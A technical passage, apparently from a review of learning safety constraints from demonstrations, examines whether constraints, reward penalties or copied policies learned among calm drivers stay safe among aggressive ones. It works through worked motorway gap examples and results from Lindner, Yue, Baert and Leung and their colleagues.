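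In five of six simulated test cases, a car that used the larger tube strayed further from its planned path than one that used the tube for the other driver's predicted mode. The smaller tubes prevented nearly as many close approaches, but the simulated driver always did what the program predicted. If a driver behaves differently from the prediction, a small tube may leave out the states that matter.

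A constraint learned among people who behave gently is the tube for gentle behaviour, so it is too small among rougher people. There, it will still permit states from which a crash is unavoidable, even if the demonstrators were flawless and the learning was exact.

### The motorway gap in three kinds of traffic

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, and the follower needs one second to react before braking at 6 m/s². It travels 25 metres while reacting and 52 while braking, so it stops after 77 metres. The gap it needs depends on how far the leader travels before stopping.

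Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine a formula for this distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for automated cars. If the follower does not accelerate while reacting, the formula reduces to

gap = vρ + v²/(2b_F) − v²/(2b_L),

where v is the speed, ρ the reaction time, and b_F and b_L the braking of the follower and leader. With b_L at 6 m/s², the two braking distances cancel and the gap is 25 metres. With b_L at 8, the leader stops in 39 metres and the gap has to be 38.

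With b_L at 3, the leader needs 104 metres to stop, and the formula wrongly gives a minimum gap of zero, because it compares only where the cars stop. Koopman and colleagues noticed that the follower can hit the leader before they stop, and added equations for such cases. In this example, the leader slows to 22 m/s during the follower's reaction time, and the gap shrinks by 1.5 metres. It shrinks by another 1.5 metres over the next second, when both cars reach 19 m/s. After that, the follower is slower and the gap widens, so the starting gap must be at least 3 metres.

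| Hardest braking by the leader | Gap needed at 25 m/s | The same gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 3 m | 0.1 s |
| 6 m/s² | 25 m | 1.0 s |
| 8 m/s² | 38 m | 1.5 s |

The failure set and the follower are the same in all three rows, and only the leader's behaviour changes. Demonstrators who satisfied the theorem's assumptions in the first kind of traffic would teach the program a limit of 3 metres, which would be correct there but unsafe in the other two.

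Real drivers wouldn't follow at 3 metres even if nobody had braked hard in front of them for years. They leave room for an emergency stop that the recordings may never contain, or they just like space. The drivers in the previous section, who kept a 1.8-second gap, would be 45 metres behind at this speed. If leaders brake at no more than 6 m/s², a minimum gap of 45 metres is 20 metres longer than necessary. In rougher traffic, the same minimum is adequate if leaders brake at no more than about 9.7 m/s². This is close to 1 g, a level that most vehicles are not designed to exceed, according to Koopman and colleagues.

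So cautious demonstrators raise the learned limit, cautious drivers around them lower it, and the two errors can cancel. This cancellation is unreliable because the recordings don't show how much of the 45 metres is a reserve against hard braking, and drivers who spend years following people who brake gently may well let that reserve shrink.

### Planning with the constraint or checking against it

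Is a constraint that is too small always dangerous? It depends on how the machine uses it.

Suppose a planner knows how the new agents can behave, and looks for driving that will never enter the learned set whatever they do. Call the failure set F, the tube learned in calm traffic B_calm and the true tube in rough traffic B_rough. Each contains the one before it:

F ⊆ B_calm ⊆ B_rough.

The planner has to avoid every state from which rough traffic could force it into B_calm. This region contains B_rough, because anyone who can be forced into a crash can be forced into B_calm, where the crashes are. It also contains nothing else, because a car outside B_rough can stay outside it for good, and so never has to enter B_calm. In symbols,

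BRT_rough(B_calm) = B_rough.

The planner starts with a constraint that was too small and recovers the correct limit for the new traffic. On the motorway, it would take the set learned among leaders that brake at 6 m/s², compute what happens if a leader brakes at 8 m/s², and keep a gap of 38 metres.

The smaller set even makes planning easier than starting from collisions alone. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². A planner that checks only for collisions must simulate about 3.5 seconds to find one, while a planner with the learned set finds a violation after one second, when the gap is 26 metres and the leader is 8 m/s slower. From that state, a collision would have been unavoidable even in calm traffic.

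Schoellig and colleagues describe a safety filter, which instead leaves the choice of actions to another controller, checks each proposed action and changes it only when necessary. The simplest kind checks whether the current state, or the next one, is in the forbidden set. At 30 metres and equal speeds, the car is outside the set learned in calm traffic, so this filter does nothing. The leader then brakes at 8 m/s². By the time the state crosses the learned boundary, full braking can no longer prevent a collision, and the car hits the leader, which has already stopped, at almost 10 m/s (35 km/h).

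This matters in practice because training filters is an obvious use for learned constraints. Yang and Sibai use a learned constraint to label simulated journeys as safe or unsafe, then train a filter on those labels. In four simulated environments, their filters outperformed two earlier methods and performed nearly as well as filters trained on the true labels. They give tailgating as an example of a failure that is hard to specify but easy for an expert to avoid. However, their method assumes that the system's dynamics are known and do not change. If traffic were rougher than it was for the expert, the labels would be too permissive near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and so would the filter.

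Whether a safety device recomputes its predictions matters more than what it is called. Schoellig and colleagues also describe predictive safety filters, which allow an action only if they can still find a backup route to a region where the car can remain safe. Such a filter has the same advantage as the planner if its predictions include cars ahead that brake at 8 m/s² and the final region is also safe in rough traffic.

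A controller that plans ahead can still depend on a tube computed earlier. Leung and colleagues computed a tube in advance, stored it as a table and used it to constrain a controller running 100 times a second. In experiments with a full-scale car, where two cars had to swap lanes, this gave smoother driving than switching to an emergency manoeuvre near the boundary, with similar safety. Their tube allowed for dangerous driving by the other car. If they had computed it only for polite drivers, the controller would have used the wrong constraint at every step.

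The planner's advantage also depends on having the correct braking limit for the new leaders. If it still uses 6 m/s², it will keep a gap of 25 metres and be no better than the filter. The learned constraint must also be a tube, with a different gap for each combination of speeds. If engineers simplify it to "never closer than 25 metres", the planner will require 25 metres to remain after both cars have stopped, so it will start with a gap of 63 metres.

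The opposite error occurs when a constraint learned in rough traffic forbids states that are safe in calm traffic. Planning cannot correct this error at all, because a planner that obeys the constraint never enters those states and so gets no evidence that they are safe.

Qadri and colleagues warn that their non-agile car, if trained with the agile car's constraint, would probably enter unsafe regions while it explores. Their agile car, if trained with the non-agile car's constraint, would take needlessly long routes. The first warning is compatible with the argument about planners, because a reinforcement learner discovers the consequences of its actions by trying them. Even a learner that eventually plans correctly may crash many times first, which is tolerable in a simulator but not on a road.

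Results on transfer can look contradictory without this distinction. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue et al., 2025) finds that transferring a constraint to a new environment can keep the resulting policy safe where corrections to the reward may fail. This is expected if the program works out a new policy for the new environment, but it does not show that the constraint could serve on its own as a check on the old policy.

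### Describing states in a way that transfers

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often argue that rewards transfer well, because what a person wants stays the same when the surroundings change. Qadri and colleagues observe that such arguments usually assume features that do not depend on the dynamics. Their own constraints were functions of the raw state (the car's position and heading). They suggest that constraints might transfer better if built on dynamics-independent features, provided the new system can match the expert's behaviour.

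On the motorway, the gap in metres is a poor feature because its safe value ranges from 3 to 38. A better one would be the braking margin, which is the actual gap minus the gap needed to stop behind this particular leader. The constraint "the margin must not fall below zero" is correct in all three kinds of traffic. But computing the margin requires knowing how hard the leader might brake, which is what changed. The feature makes the constraint portable by moving the assumption about other drivers from the constraint into a measurement, where engineers can at least see and correct it.

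The condition that the agent match the expert also matters. A loaded lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² cannot safely follow as closely as the recorded cars did, so any margin computed from a car's braking would be wrong for the lorry.

Demonstrations from several environments may help to separate what the expert avoids from what the surroundings make unavoidable. For rewards, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that transfer is possible when demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Its program first cycles through the available environments, then chooses those that will most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. Qadri and colleagues propose a similar approach for constraints that would keep only what is common to the sets learned under different dynamics.

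Another option is to learn the failure set from the start. Chou and colleagues say their method generalises across system dynamics. It uses the known dynamics and evaluates whole routes, so when a better-scoring route runs through the tube and into an obstacle, the method does not have to classify every state along the way as forbidden. This leaves it unclear which state violated the constraint, so the method may be able to guarantee only a small part of the constraint.

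## Which transfers best to aggressive surroundings: a constraint, a reward penalty or a copied policy?

A car can carry what it learned from demonstrations in calm traffic into rougher traffic in three forms: a copy of how the demonstrators drove, a reward penalty for close following, or a constraint that caps close following and leaves the car to work out a new way to stay under the cap. Lindner and colleagues compared all three in a simulator, with demonstrations given among defensive drivers and a test among aggressive ones, and found that only the constraint kept the car within the limits.

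### From defensive to aggressive drivers at an intersection

The experiment used highway-env, a simple two-dimensional driving simulator. The car approached a four-way intersection, where it could speed up or slow down and turn left, turn right or go straight. A formula with five adjustable parameters set the other drivers' acceleration. Defensive drivers kept larger distances to other vehicles than aggressive drivers did.

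The demonstrators were artificial too. Each wanted to leave by one of the three exits, and each had randomly drawn preferences about speed and heading. All of them pursued their own reward within the same four limits:

| What the limit covers | Largest permitted share of steps |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the speed limit | 0.2 |
| Being too close to another car | 0.2 |
| Being in a collision | 0.05 |
| Being off the road | 0.1 |

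The program had no access to the limits or the rewards. It built the convex hull of the demonstrators' averages on these four features, then searched for the best policy inside the hull, this time among aggressive drivers. It tried batches of random driving rules in the simulator, kept those that broke the fewest constraints and sampled the next batch near them. Once enough rules in a batch broke no constraints, it kept the ones with the highest reward. If the search found nothing inside the hull, the car stood still before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward.

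The penalty came from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Lindner and colleagues adapted it to find the part that the demonstrators' inferred rewards shared, and added that part to the reward for the new task. The copying method was an idealised form of imitation learning that no real imitator could outperform. It took the demonstrators' exact policies and used whichever earned the most reward on the new task.

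The researchers ran each method with five random seeds and 30 different numbers of demonstrations. The constraint method was consistently safe, and with about 200 demonstrations its policies also earned high rewards. Every policy it found inside the hull respected the true limits. The penalty method earned decent rewards but tended to be unsafe. Its cars usually avoided crashes, which lowered their reward anyway, but they ignored limits that kept them from earning more reward, such as the speed limit and the distance to other cars.

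The copied policies did better than the constraint method when the traffic stayed the same, because they needed no search, but they became unsafe among aggressive drivers. They also failed at the new task of going straight on, because the demonstrators had only turned left or right and there was no suitable policy to copy. The constraint method still produced safe policies that performed well on that task.

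### Why the limit carries over and the policy does not

The proof that the hull is safe still works when the traffic changes. Write f_P(π) for the feature expectations of policy π in traffic P, and φⱼ for the weights that turn them into the j-th cost. Every safe demonstrator then satisfies

φⱼ · f_P(πᵢ) ≤ ξⱼ.

Suppose that the traffic changes to P′, and that a new policy π has feature expectations there that fall inside the old hull, so that f_P′(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ f_P(πᵢ). Its cost in the new traffic is

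φⱼ · f_P′(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ φⱼ · f_P(πᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ ξⱼ = ξⱼ.

The argument doesn't use the transition model. The hull describes how much speeding and close following is acceptable, and if 12 per cent is acceptable, it is acceptable whatever traffic produced it.

A copied policy has no such protection, because the same driving produces different averages in different traffic. Carla, from the earlier example, is too close to the car ahead 12 per cent of the time, and the true limit is 20 per cent. Among aggressive drivers, who pull into the space in front of her, the same habits might leave her too close 25 per cent of the time, so a car that copied her would break the limit. A car that has to stay within the hull must drive differently, perhaps by slowing down earlier, to bring the share back to 12 per cent or less.

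Lindner and colleagues found the same pattern in 10 × 10 grids, which are small enough to solve exactly. Each grid had 20 goal cells and 10 limited cells that the agent could enter only so often. The agent took a random action 20 per cent of the time in training but always moved as intended when deployed. Over 100 random seeds, the constraint method always returned safe policies, and their reward approached the best safe value as demonstrations accumulated. The copied policies matched it exactly when the random actions remained, but broke the limits when those actions were removed.

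Better control can make a policy unsafe. Suppose a policy steps towards a limited cell once per journey. If the random actions are spread evenly over the five possible moves, it reaches the cell 84 per cent of the time in training and every time in use. A demonstrator who used up an allowance of 0.84 in training would therefore exceed it in use.

None of the three penalty methods in the grids was reliably safe, even when nothing changed between training and use. One had access to the demonstrators' true rewards and earned high rewards, but it broke the limits. In one analysis, the other two became safe with more demonstrations but then earned low rewards.

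### How the test favoured the constraint

The proof guarantees that any policy that really lay inside the hull was safe, so it was largely expected that all of them would be. The result does confirm that the program estimated the averages well enough. It was less predictable that the car could still earn a high reward under limits learned this way.

The car also had a large advantage over a car on a real road, because its search took place among the aggressive drivers and it could try bad driving rules, crash in simulation and discard them. The planner in the previous section was in the same situation. If the researchers had taken the policy the program found among defensive drivers and used it unchanged among aggressive ones, it would have been another copied policy. The car also can't detect a change in traffic from a constraint on long-run averages.

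There may be no policy inside the hull. The hull of Ann, Ben and Carla never extends beyond a 12 per cent share of close following. If other drivers cut in so often that even the most careful policy is too close 15 per cent of the time, the program finds no policy, although the true limit of 20 per cent would permit that one. The car then falls back on standing still, which is tolerable at an intersection but hazardous in a motorway lane. The engineers, not the demonstrations, supplied the knowledge that standing still is safe.

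The aggressive drivers came nearer, but the distance limit still made sense because "too close" meant the same thing in both kinds of traffic. The researchers did not test surroundings in which the same distance becomes more dangerous. If cars ahead start to brake harder, as in the previous section, a car that keeps 30 metres away can satisfy a 25-metre limit and still be unsafe. The proof remains correct in that case, but it guarantees only that the car obeys the limit.

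The limits were lenient by the standards of real roads, since a threshold of 0.05 lets a car spend one step in twenty in a collision. More careful demonstrators would make the transfer harder. If none of them ever collided, the exact hull would allow only policies that never collide, but no policy could avoid every collision among drivers who sometimes hit even a stationary car.

The choice of features also mattered. The simulator described driving with nine features, including the exit taken, the speed and the heading, but Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only the four that describe danger. They note that using all nine would take more, and more diverse, demonstrations. In the test where the car had to go straight, none of the demonstrators had done so, and a hull that included the exit taken would have forbidden going straight.

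Only the surrounding agents were defensive. The demonstrators had reasons to go as far as the limits allowed, so the experiment tests a change in how surrounding agents behave without also involving cautious demonstrators, who would probably have left more cars standing still.

### A penalty is a price

In a single environment, a reward penalty can produce the same policy as a constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under mild conditions, maximising a reward r with a limit on the cost c gives the same policy as maximising r − λc with no limit, if λ has the right value. Their result applies to agents that value varied actions as well as reward. Here λ is the amount of reward deducted per unit of cost, but its right value depends on the rewards, the traffic and the limit on c.

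In their survey, Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two paths to a goal. The shorter path is worth 10 but passes through a forbidden state, and the longer path is worth 9 and avoids it. The demonstrators always take the longer one. Their choice can be explained by a constraint that forbids the state, or by a penalty of 1 + η for entering it, where η is any positive number. With the penalty, the shorter path is worth 10 − 1 − η = 9 − η, which is less than 9, so the machine also takes the longer path.

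In a new environment, the shorter path is still worth 10 before the penalty, but the longer one is worth only 9 − 2η. The penalty reduces the shorter path to 9 − η, which is still more than the longer path. With η = 0.5, the values are 8.5 and 8, so the machine enters the forbidden state. A machine that uses the constraint instead still takes the longer path, because the constraint rules out the forbidden state whatever the rewards.

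Aggressive traffic can change rewards in this way. The shorter path corresponds to squeezing into a small gap, and the longer path to waiting for a bigger one. The wait is longer among aggressive drivers than among considerate ones, so the safe choice loses value while the penalty for the unsafe one stays the same. The penalty therefore fails in aggressive traffic, where the car needs it most.

A large enough penalty works like a hard constraint if rewards are bounded and some policy never breaks the limit, because every violation then loses more reward than it gains. But the demonstrations don't show how large the penalty has to be. They show only that it exceeds 1 in the first environment, and any value above 1 explains them equally well. For a soft constraint, a very large penalty is wrong. A car that is allowed to be too close 20 per cent of the time would try never to be too close, and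 might never enter the intersection.

Liu and colleagues also consider learning a penalty first and then converting it into a constraint. The conversion requires the right value of λ, and finding that value means solving the constrained problem anyway, so it is unclear whether learning the penalty first saves any work.

An example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows how a reward penalty goes wrong under a soft constraint. An agent chooses between two actions, and the constraint allows the second at most 75 per cent of the time. The actions could be two roads, the second a short cut through a village. The short cut is worth 2 more to the driver than the main road. Because she values variety, she would take it about 88 per cent of the time without the limit, which holds her to 75 per cent.

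A program that ignores the limit observes a driver taking the short cut three times as often as the main road, and infers that the short cut is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more. Its actual advantage is 2, so a penalty of 0.9 reproduces her driving perfectly. If traffic on the main road worsens and raises that advantage to 3, the same penalty leaves 2.1, and the program takes the short cut 89 per cent of the time. A penalty of 1.9 would have kept it at 75 per cent.

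### When no single penalty will do

Lindner and colleagues prove two further results about penalties, both using the same small example. There is one state with two actions, and the agent may choose each action at most half the time, so the only permitted policy is an even split. A delivery firm might face such a rule if it were allowed to send no more than half of its vans down each of two residential streets.

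Their first proposition is that a reward inferred from lawful behaviour can still lead to unlawful behaviour. A reward that explains an even split of the vans must be the same for both streets. But then sending every van down the first street earns as much reward as splitting them, and a program that searches for the best policy may well select that instead.

The second proposition concerns two demonstrators who follow the same rule for different purposes. The first demonstrator values the streets equally, so a shared penalty must be equal on both. The second gains 1 more from the second street, so the penalty must be exactly 1 larger there. No single penalty can meet both conditions, so none can represent the constraint that both demonstrators obey.

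This example is artificial, and the first problem disappears for agents that value variety, because equal rewards then lead to an exactly even split. The second problem remains, and it matters for driving because demonstrators differ in what they want. A penalty that restrains a commuter may not restrain someone who is late for a flight.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask more generally when an inferred reward will still produce the right behaviour after a change. Their program is given the constraint and learns the reward, the reverse of inverse constraint learning. They prove that, for agents whose objective favours variety, the inferred reward works under all nearby transition models and all thresholds only if it matches the true reward up to an added constant. Adding 5 to every reward does no harm, but any other error leads to wrong behaviour under some nearby transition model or threshold.

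Demonstrations from one environment don't usually pin the reward down that well. They leave it open whether the true reward also contains a term of the form

Δ(s, a) = η(s) − γ E[η(s′)],

where η assigns an arbitrary number to each state and s′ is the next state. Such a term amounts to a payment for being in a state, which the agent then repays, on average, at the next step. Over a whole journey the payments cancel out and leave the best policy unchanged. But the average runs over the next states that the old traffic produced. In new traffic, the next states have different probabilities, the payments no longer cancel, and a harmless term starts to affect decisions. With more than one state and no restriction on the form of the reward, the paper proves that this kind of generalisation is impossible.

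Engineers can avoid this ambiguity about the reward by restricting it in advance to a weighted sum of a few features. If no such sum can reproduce either the terms Δ or the safety costs, the demonstrations determine the reward exactly. Anyone who knows the original transition model can check this condition. But the standard requires exactly the right policy in every nearby environment, so a reward that fails it may still lead to nearly correct driving after a small change.

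### What an explicit constraint costs

Penalties remain attractive because they are easier to learn. Learning a constraint means finding the cost function, its multiplier λ and the policy together, while learning a penalty can combine the cost function and λ into one term. Yue et al. cite a 2024 study by Hugessen and colleagues, which found that this simplification did not harm performance. They then ask what disadvantages it has when the environment changes.

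Their first result favours the penalty, which they call a reward correction. They derive upper limits on the number of samples each method needs for a given accuracy. The limit for constraints is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², ignoring other constants. This factor is 11 for γ = 0.7, the value in their grid experiments, and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The extra samples go towards estimating which actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's choice, because the constraint must forbid those actions.

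The second result is about safety after a change. In one example, an agent crosses a grid of 2 × 5 cells to a goal worth 10, with γ = 0.7 and one forbidden cell on the direct route. At the cell before it, the agent can go up into the forbidden cell or right around it. A penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell gives these values:

up: −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9

right: 0.7 × 3.43 = 2.4

The agent goes right, as the demonstrator did. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some cells sometimes send the agent in a random direction. Going up is now worth −3 + 0.7 × 14 = 6.8 and going right only 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. It would do so even without the randomness. If only the goal's value changes, by a factor k, going up is worth 4.9k − 3 and going right 2.4k, so the agent switches once k exceeds about 1.2, a 20 per cent rise in the reward.

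In the first environment, the penalty leaves the value of the safe action above that of the forbidden one by some margin, 0.5 in this example. According to the theorem behind the example, the transfer is unsafe if the change of environment raises the forbidden action's value, relative to the alternatives, by more than that margin. Yue et al. attribute such rises to changes in the reward, the transition model and the expert's policy. A learned cost is vulnerable to the last two but not to the first, because its definition of danger does not depend on the size of the new task's reward.

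They tested both methods in four grids of 7 × 7 cells. After training, they raised the chance of a random action from 5 to 10 per cent, and the reward at the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the respective grids. The penalty method converged faster in training, but its policies entered forbidden cells in the changed grids. There, the costs of the constraint method's policies fell to zero and their rewards approached the expert's.

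The result was similar for a simulated running robot that had to stay out of a region behind it, even though its rewards rose by only 10 per cent and its observations became slightly noisy. These experiments used only three random seeds each, and the large rises in reward in the grids were almost certain to outweigh a penalty. A test with a soft constraint raised the reward at the goal more gradually, from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The penalty stayed safe up to 1.4 and failed from 1.6 onwards, while the learned cost was safe throughout.

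### Where a learned cost fails too

The guarantee for constraints applies only to hard constraints, and only to actions that were both tempting and forbidden in the old environment and still are in the new one. A car that learned its limits among drivers who brake gently has no learned constraint against a 30-metre gap, because that gap was safe there. If drivers in the new environment brake hard enough to make the gap dangerous, the guarantee does not cover it.

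The proof also seems to have a gap. It assumes that the learned cost falls on the forbidden action itself, but the paper's definition of a valid cost requires only that the total cost following the action be positive. Some or all of that cost may fall on the state that the action led to in the original environment. If the action leads to a different dangerous state in the new environment, the learned cost may miss it.

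Yue et al. give a case in which the learned cost fails for soft constraints. Suppose a visit to a certain cell has a true cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.8 (omitting a discount factor common to all the numbers). The expert avoids the cell. A learned cost of 0.85 explains this equally well, since it also exceeds 0.8. In the new environment, an attempt to enter the cell succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. The learned expected cost is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is within the threshold, but the true expected cost is 0.9. The machine therefore takes a route that the true constraint forbids.

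The program went wrong here because it relied on a guess at the size of the cost, much as a penalty method relies on a guess at the size of the penalty. Lindner and colleagues' hull needs no such guess. If no demonstrator ever entered the cell, the hull allows no visits, however likely an attempt is to succeed. In this example the hull would be safe but too restrictive, since the true constraint permits a visit with probability up to 0.8.

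Yue et al. also give a condition under which a learned cost leads to a policy that is nearly optimal in a new environment, not just safe. It assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that the agent visits every permitted state with some minimum frequency. The possible loss grows with the error in the learned cost and with the difference between the two transition models. The guarantee is mostly theoretical because its constants are so large. With five actions and γ = 0.9, one factor in the bound is 5¹², or about 244 million, so the remaining error would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

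### Constraints that carry the old task with them

The demonstrators' task can also affect a learned constraint. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) tested this by moving learned constraints between two simulated robots and two tasks. The method draws boxes around the region of feature space that the demonstrators occupied and treats everything outside the boxes as a violation. It turns the boxes into readable rules, such as "a sensor reading above 0.3 is forbidden". It can later remove rules that a learning robot hardly ever breaks, because the demonstrators probably had no reason to avoid the regions those rules forbid.

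The method uses the same insight as the convex hull but lacks its guarantee. The paper wrongly claims that a union of boxes is always convex. In its introductory example, two boxes form an L, and a mixture of two points in the L can lie outside it.

One robot was a simple "Point" that turns and moves forwards or backwards, and the other was a two-wheeled "Car". In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a place while avoiding hazards. In the Push task, it had to push a box there. The researchers trained a new policy each time, under constraints learned from the robot and task in the first column, and averaged over ten trials. The true cost counts contact with hazards, so lower is better:

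| Constraints learned from | Used for | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | Point, Goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car, Goal | Point, Goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point, Push | Point, Goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Point, Push | Point, Push | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Point, Goal | Point, Push | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Constraints from the Push task were over-restrictive for the Goal task, so the robot rarely touched hazards but also rarely reached goals. Constraints from the Goal task were under-restrictive for the Push task, and the cost doubled. Baert and colleagues conclude that constraints transfer better between robots than between tasks. The table only partly supports this, since the Car's constraints raised the Point's cost by almost half. Giving the Car the Point's constraints was worse for reward, which fell from 15.1 to 4.9 on the Goal task.

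These tests didn't change the surroundings, so they don't measure the effect of aggression, but they do suggest why the transfer at the intersection went so well. Lindner and colleagues gave their program four features, each describing a danger, while Baert and colleagues gave theirs twenty, including the robot's speed and acceleration along two axes. A robot that is pushing a box probably moves differently from one that is not, and a program trained only on pushing can't determine which of those differences matter for safety. Similarly, a program trained only on people driving among defensive drivers may treat the speeds and gaps typical of calm traffic as limits that apply everywhere.

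## What happens when assumptions about other people are themselves learned from data?

At the simulated intersection, the program could test its driving among aggressive drivers before it settled on a policy. A car on a real road has to decide in advance what other drivers might do. If it guards against everything they could physically do, it will treat ordinary traffic as dangerous, because a driver in the next lane could always swerve into it. If it assumes that other drivers will behave sensibly, it has no protection from one who does swerve.

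In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) use data from safe interactions to learn which controls people use when they avoid a collision. Their method then guards against only the worst behaviour within that set. It produces a safety concept, a rule that gives every traffic situation a safety score and a set of actions that preserve safety. An earlier paper by Leung, Bajcsy, Schmerling and Pavone used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the game against a worst-case disturbance, to describe a family of such rules that differ mainly in what they assume about the other driver.

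### How fast a driver lets a hazard approach

The method describes collision avoidance with a control barrier function. This is a score b for each state that is positive when the state is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the danger. For one car following another, b can simply be the gap in metres. The score may fall, but only at a limited rate:

db/dt ≥ −α(b)

The function α is zero when b is zero and increases with b. A driver who obeys the condition can approach quickly from far away, must approach more slowly as the gap shrinks, and can't approach at all once b reaches zero, so b never becomes negative. The function b counts as a barrier function only if every safe state has an available action that satisfies the condition.

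Suppose α(b) = pb, with p = 0.5 per second. The driver may close in at up to 10 m/s when the gap is 20 metres, and at up to 2 m/s when it is 4 metres. A driver with p = 1 may approach twice as fast. So α describes how fast a driver lets a hazard approach, and two people can agree on what a collision is but have very different α functions.

Braking complicates this, because it changes the car's speed, and only the speed changes the gap. The driver's action therefore first appears in the second derivative of b. A high-order control barrier function handles this by applying the same condition twice:

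ψ₀ = b

ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁(ψ₀)

ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂(ψ₁) ≥ 0

If ψ₁ is positive, the gap isn't closing too fast. The condition on ψ₂ makes the driver brake early enough to keep it that way. When both α functions are straight lines with slopes p₁ and p₂, the condition for car-following becomes

a_L − a_F + (p₁ + p₂)(v_L − v_F) + p₁p₂b ≥ 0,

where a and v are the accelerations and speeds of the leader and the follower. Suppose the gap is 20 metres, the follower is 8 m/s faster and the leader holds a steady speed. With both slopes at 0.5, the follower must brake at 3 m/s² or more. With both at 1, she may still accelerate at up to 4 m/s².

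### Fitting the rule to recorded drivers

In this method, engineers define what a collision is, and the program learns only the α functions. Training requires only recordings of safe driving, on the assumption that reasonable drivers stay out of situations where a collision would be unavoidable.

A steep enough α would permit every recorded action, and almost any other action too, so the program also needs a reason to keep the rule tight. Leung and colleagues choose the parameters p that minimise this loss, averaged over the recorded moments:

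β₁ max(−ψ₂, 0) + β₂ max(tanh ψ₂, 0) + β₃ max(−ψ₁, 0) + β₄ max(tanh ψ₁, 0) + β₅‖p‖²

The terms with β₁ and β₃ penalise a rule that recorded drivers would have broken, and those with β₂ and β₄ penalise a rule that leaves these drivers room to spare. Because tanh levels off at 1, a car far from any other has little influence on the fit. The last term discourages large parameters. In a first test, with a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, β₁ and β₃ were 1 and the other weights were 0.001. The program closely recovered the simulated driver's behaviour with three of the four kinds of α function tested.

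The main experiment used recordings of cars weaving through traffic on a highway. The researchers assumed the program could not observe the other car's steering and braking, so a neural network predicted a range for these controls, three standard deviations either side of the average. The program then used the worst value in that range. The α functions that worked best were straight lines, so two numbers described how these drivers avoided collisions.

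### Who has to make room

Either car can satisfy the learned condition by stopping the gap from closing. In the reachability game, the car that moves second has to do this. In the example with slopes of 0.5, the condition reduces to a_L − a_F ≥ 3. If the automated car is the follower and moves first, it can hold its speed, and the leader must then accelerate at 3 m/s² or more to satisfy the condition. A safety rule built this way would rely on other drivers to keep the automated car safe.

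Leung and colleagues therefore reverse the order:

min over u_B, max over u_A, of dV/dt

Here V is the safety score, u_B is the other driver's action and u_A is the automated car's. The other driver moves first and may do anything that leaves the car at least one action that satisfies the condition. If the car can brake at up to 6 m/s², the driver ahead may brake at up to 3 m/s², and at that limit the car must brake as hard as it can.

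In an ordinary game of this kind, the second player has the advantage of seeing the first player's move. The paper proves that a shared constraint gives the advantage to the first player instead, because the second has to satisfy the constraint whatever the first one did. Letting the other driver go first therefore makes the rule more cautious, though it still assumes that she will always leave the car a move that satisfies the constraint.

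### Results on a grid and on US 101

The researchers compared the learned rule with the worst-case rule and two simpler ones. One of these assumes that both cars brake as hard as they can without steering, the other that both keep their current velocity. Each rule looked two seconds ahead. The percentages are shares of a grid of possible states for two cars:

| Rule | Safe here, unsafe in the worst case | Unsafe here, safe in the worst case | Unsafe in total |
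|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | – | – | 10.92% |
| Learned from drivers | 1.30% | 0.15% | 9.77% |
| Both cars brake | 1.52% | 2.52% | 11.92% |
| Constant velocity | 1.49% | 2.79% | 12.22% |

The learned rule treated as safe about 12 per cent of the region that the worst-case rule treats as unsafe, and it marked only a small additional area as unsafe (0.15 per cent). The two simpler rules assume a less hostile driver than the worst-case rule does, but they marked more of the grid as unsafe because they also fix what the automated car does, so it can't steer away from collisions it could otherwise avoid. The learned rule's additional unsafe area probably has a similar cause, since that rule also restricts the automated car's responses.

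The grid gives equal weight to every state, including cars pointing up to 72 degrees off the direction of the road, so these percentages don't show how often a driver would notice the difference. The shape of the unsafe region matters more. In the example the paper plots, the worst-case region is wide enough to include cars travelling alongside in the next lane, so most motorway driving would count as unsafe. The learned region is much narrower because the recorded drivers mostly stayed in their lanes when close to other cars.

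The researchers also scored recorded traffic on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles. The recordings contain no collisions, so the researchers expected every moment to score above zero, the range that counts as safe.

| Rule | Lowest score | 5th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | −0.38 | 0.24 | 4.04 |
| Learned from drivers | −0.37 | 0.23 | 4.17 |
| Constant velocity | −0.01 | 0.55 | 4.21 |
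| Both cars brake | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.52 |

In the tightest situations, the learned rule was almost identical to the worst-case rule, so it removed few false alarms there. Only the braking rule rated every moment safe, and the paper describes that rule as too optimistic. The criticism is plausible, but this dataset can't confirm it because traffic without collisions can reveal false alarms but not missed dangers. Any rule that rated every moment safe would have passed this test.

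### Cautious drivers as a model of everyone else

Leung and colleagues acknowledge that other drivers may break the learned condition, "invalidating assurances provided by the synthesized safety concept". They suggest adding a detector for unusual behaviour. The problem is worse when the recordings come from cautious drivers, because the program uses those drivers as a model of everyone the car will meet.

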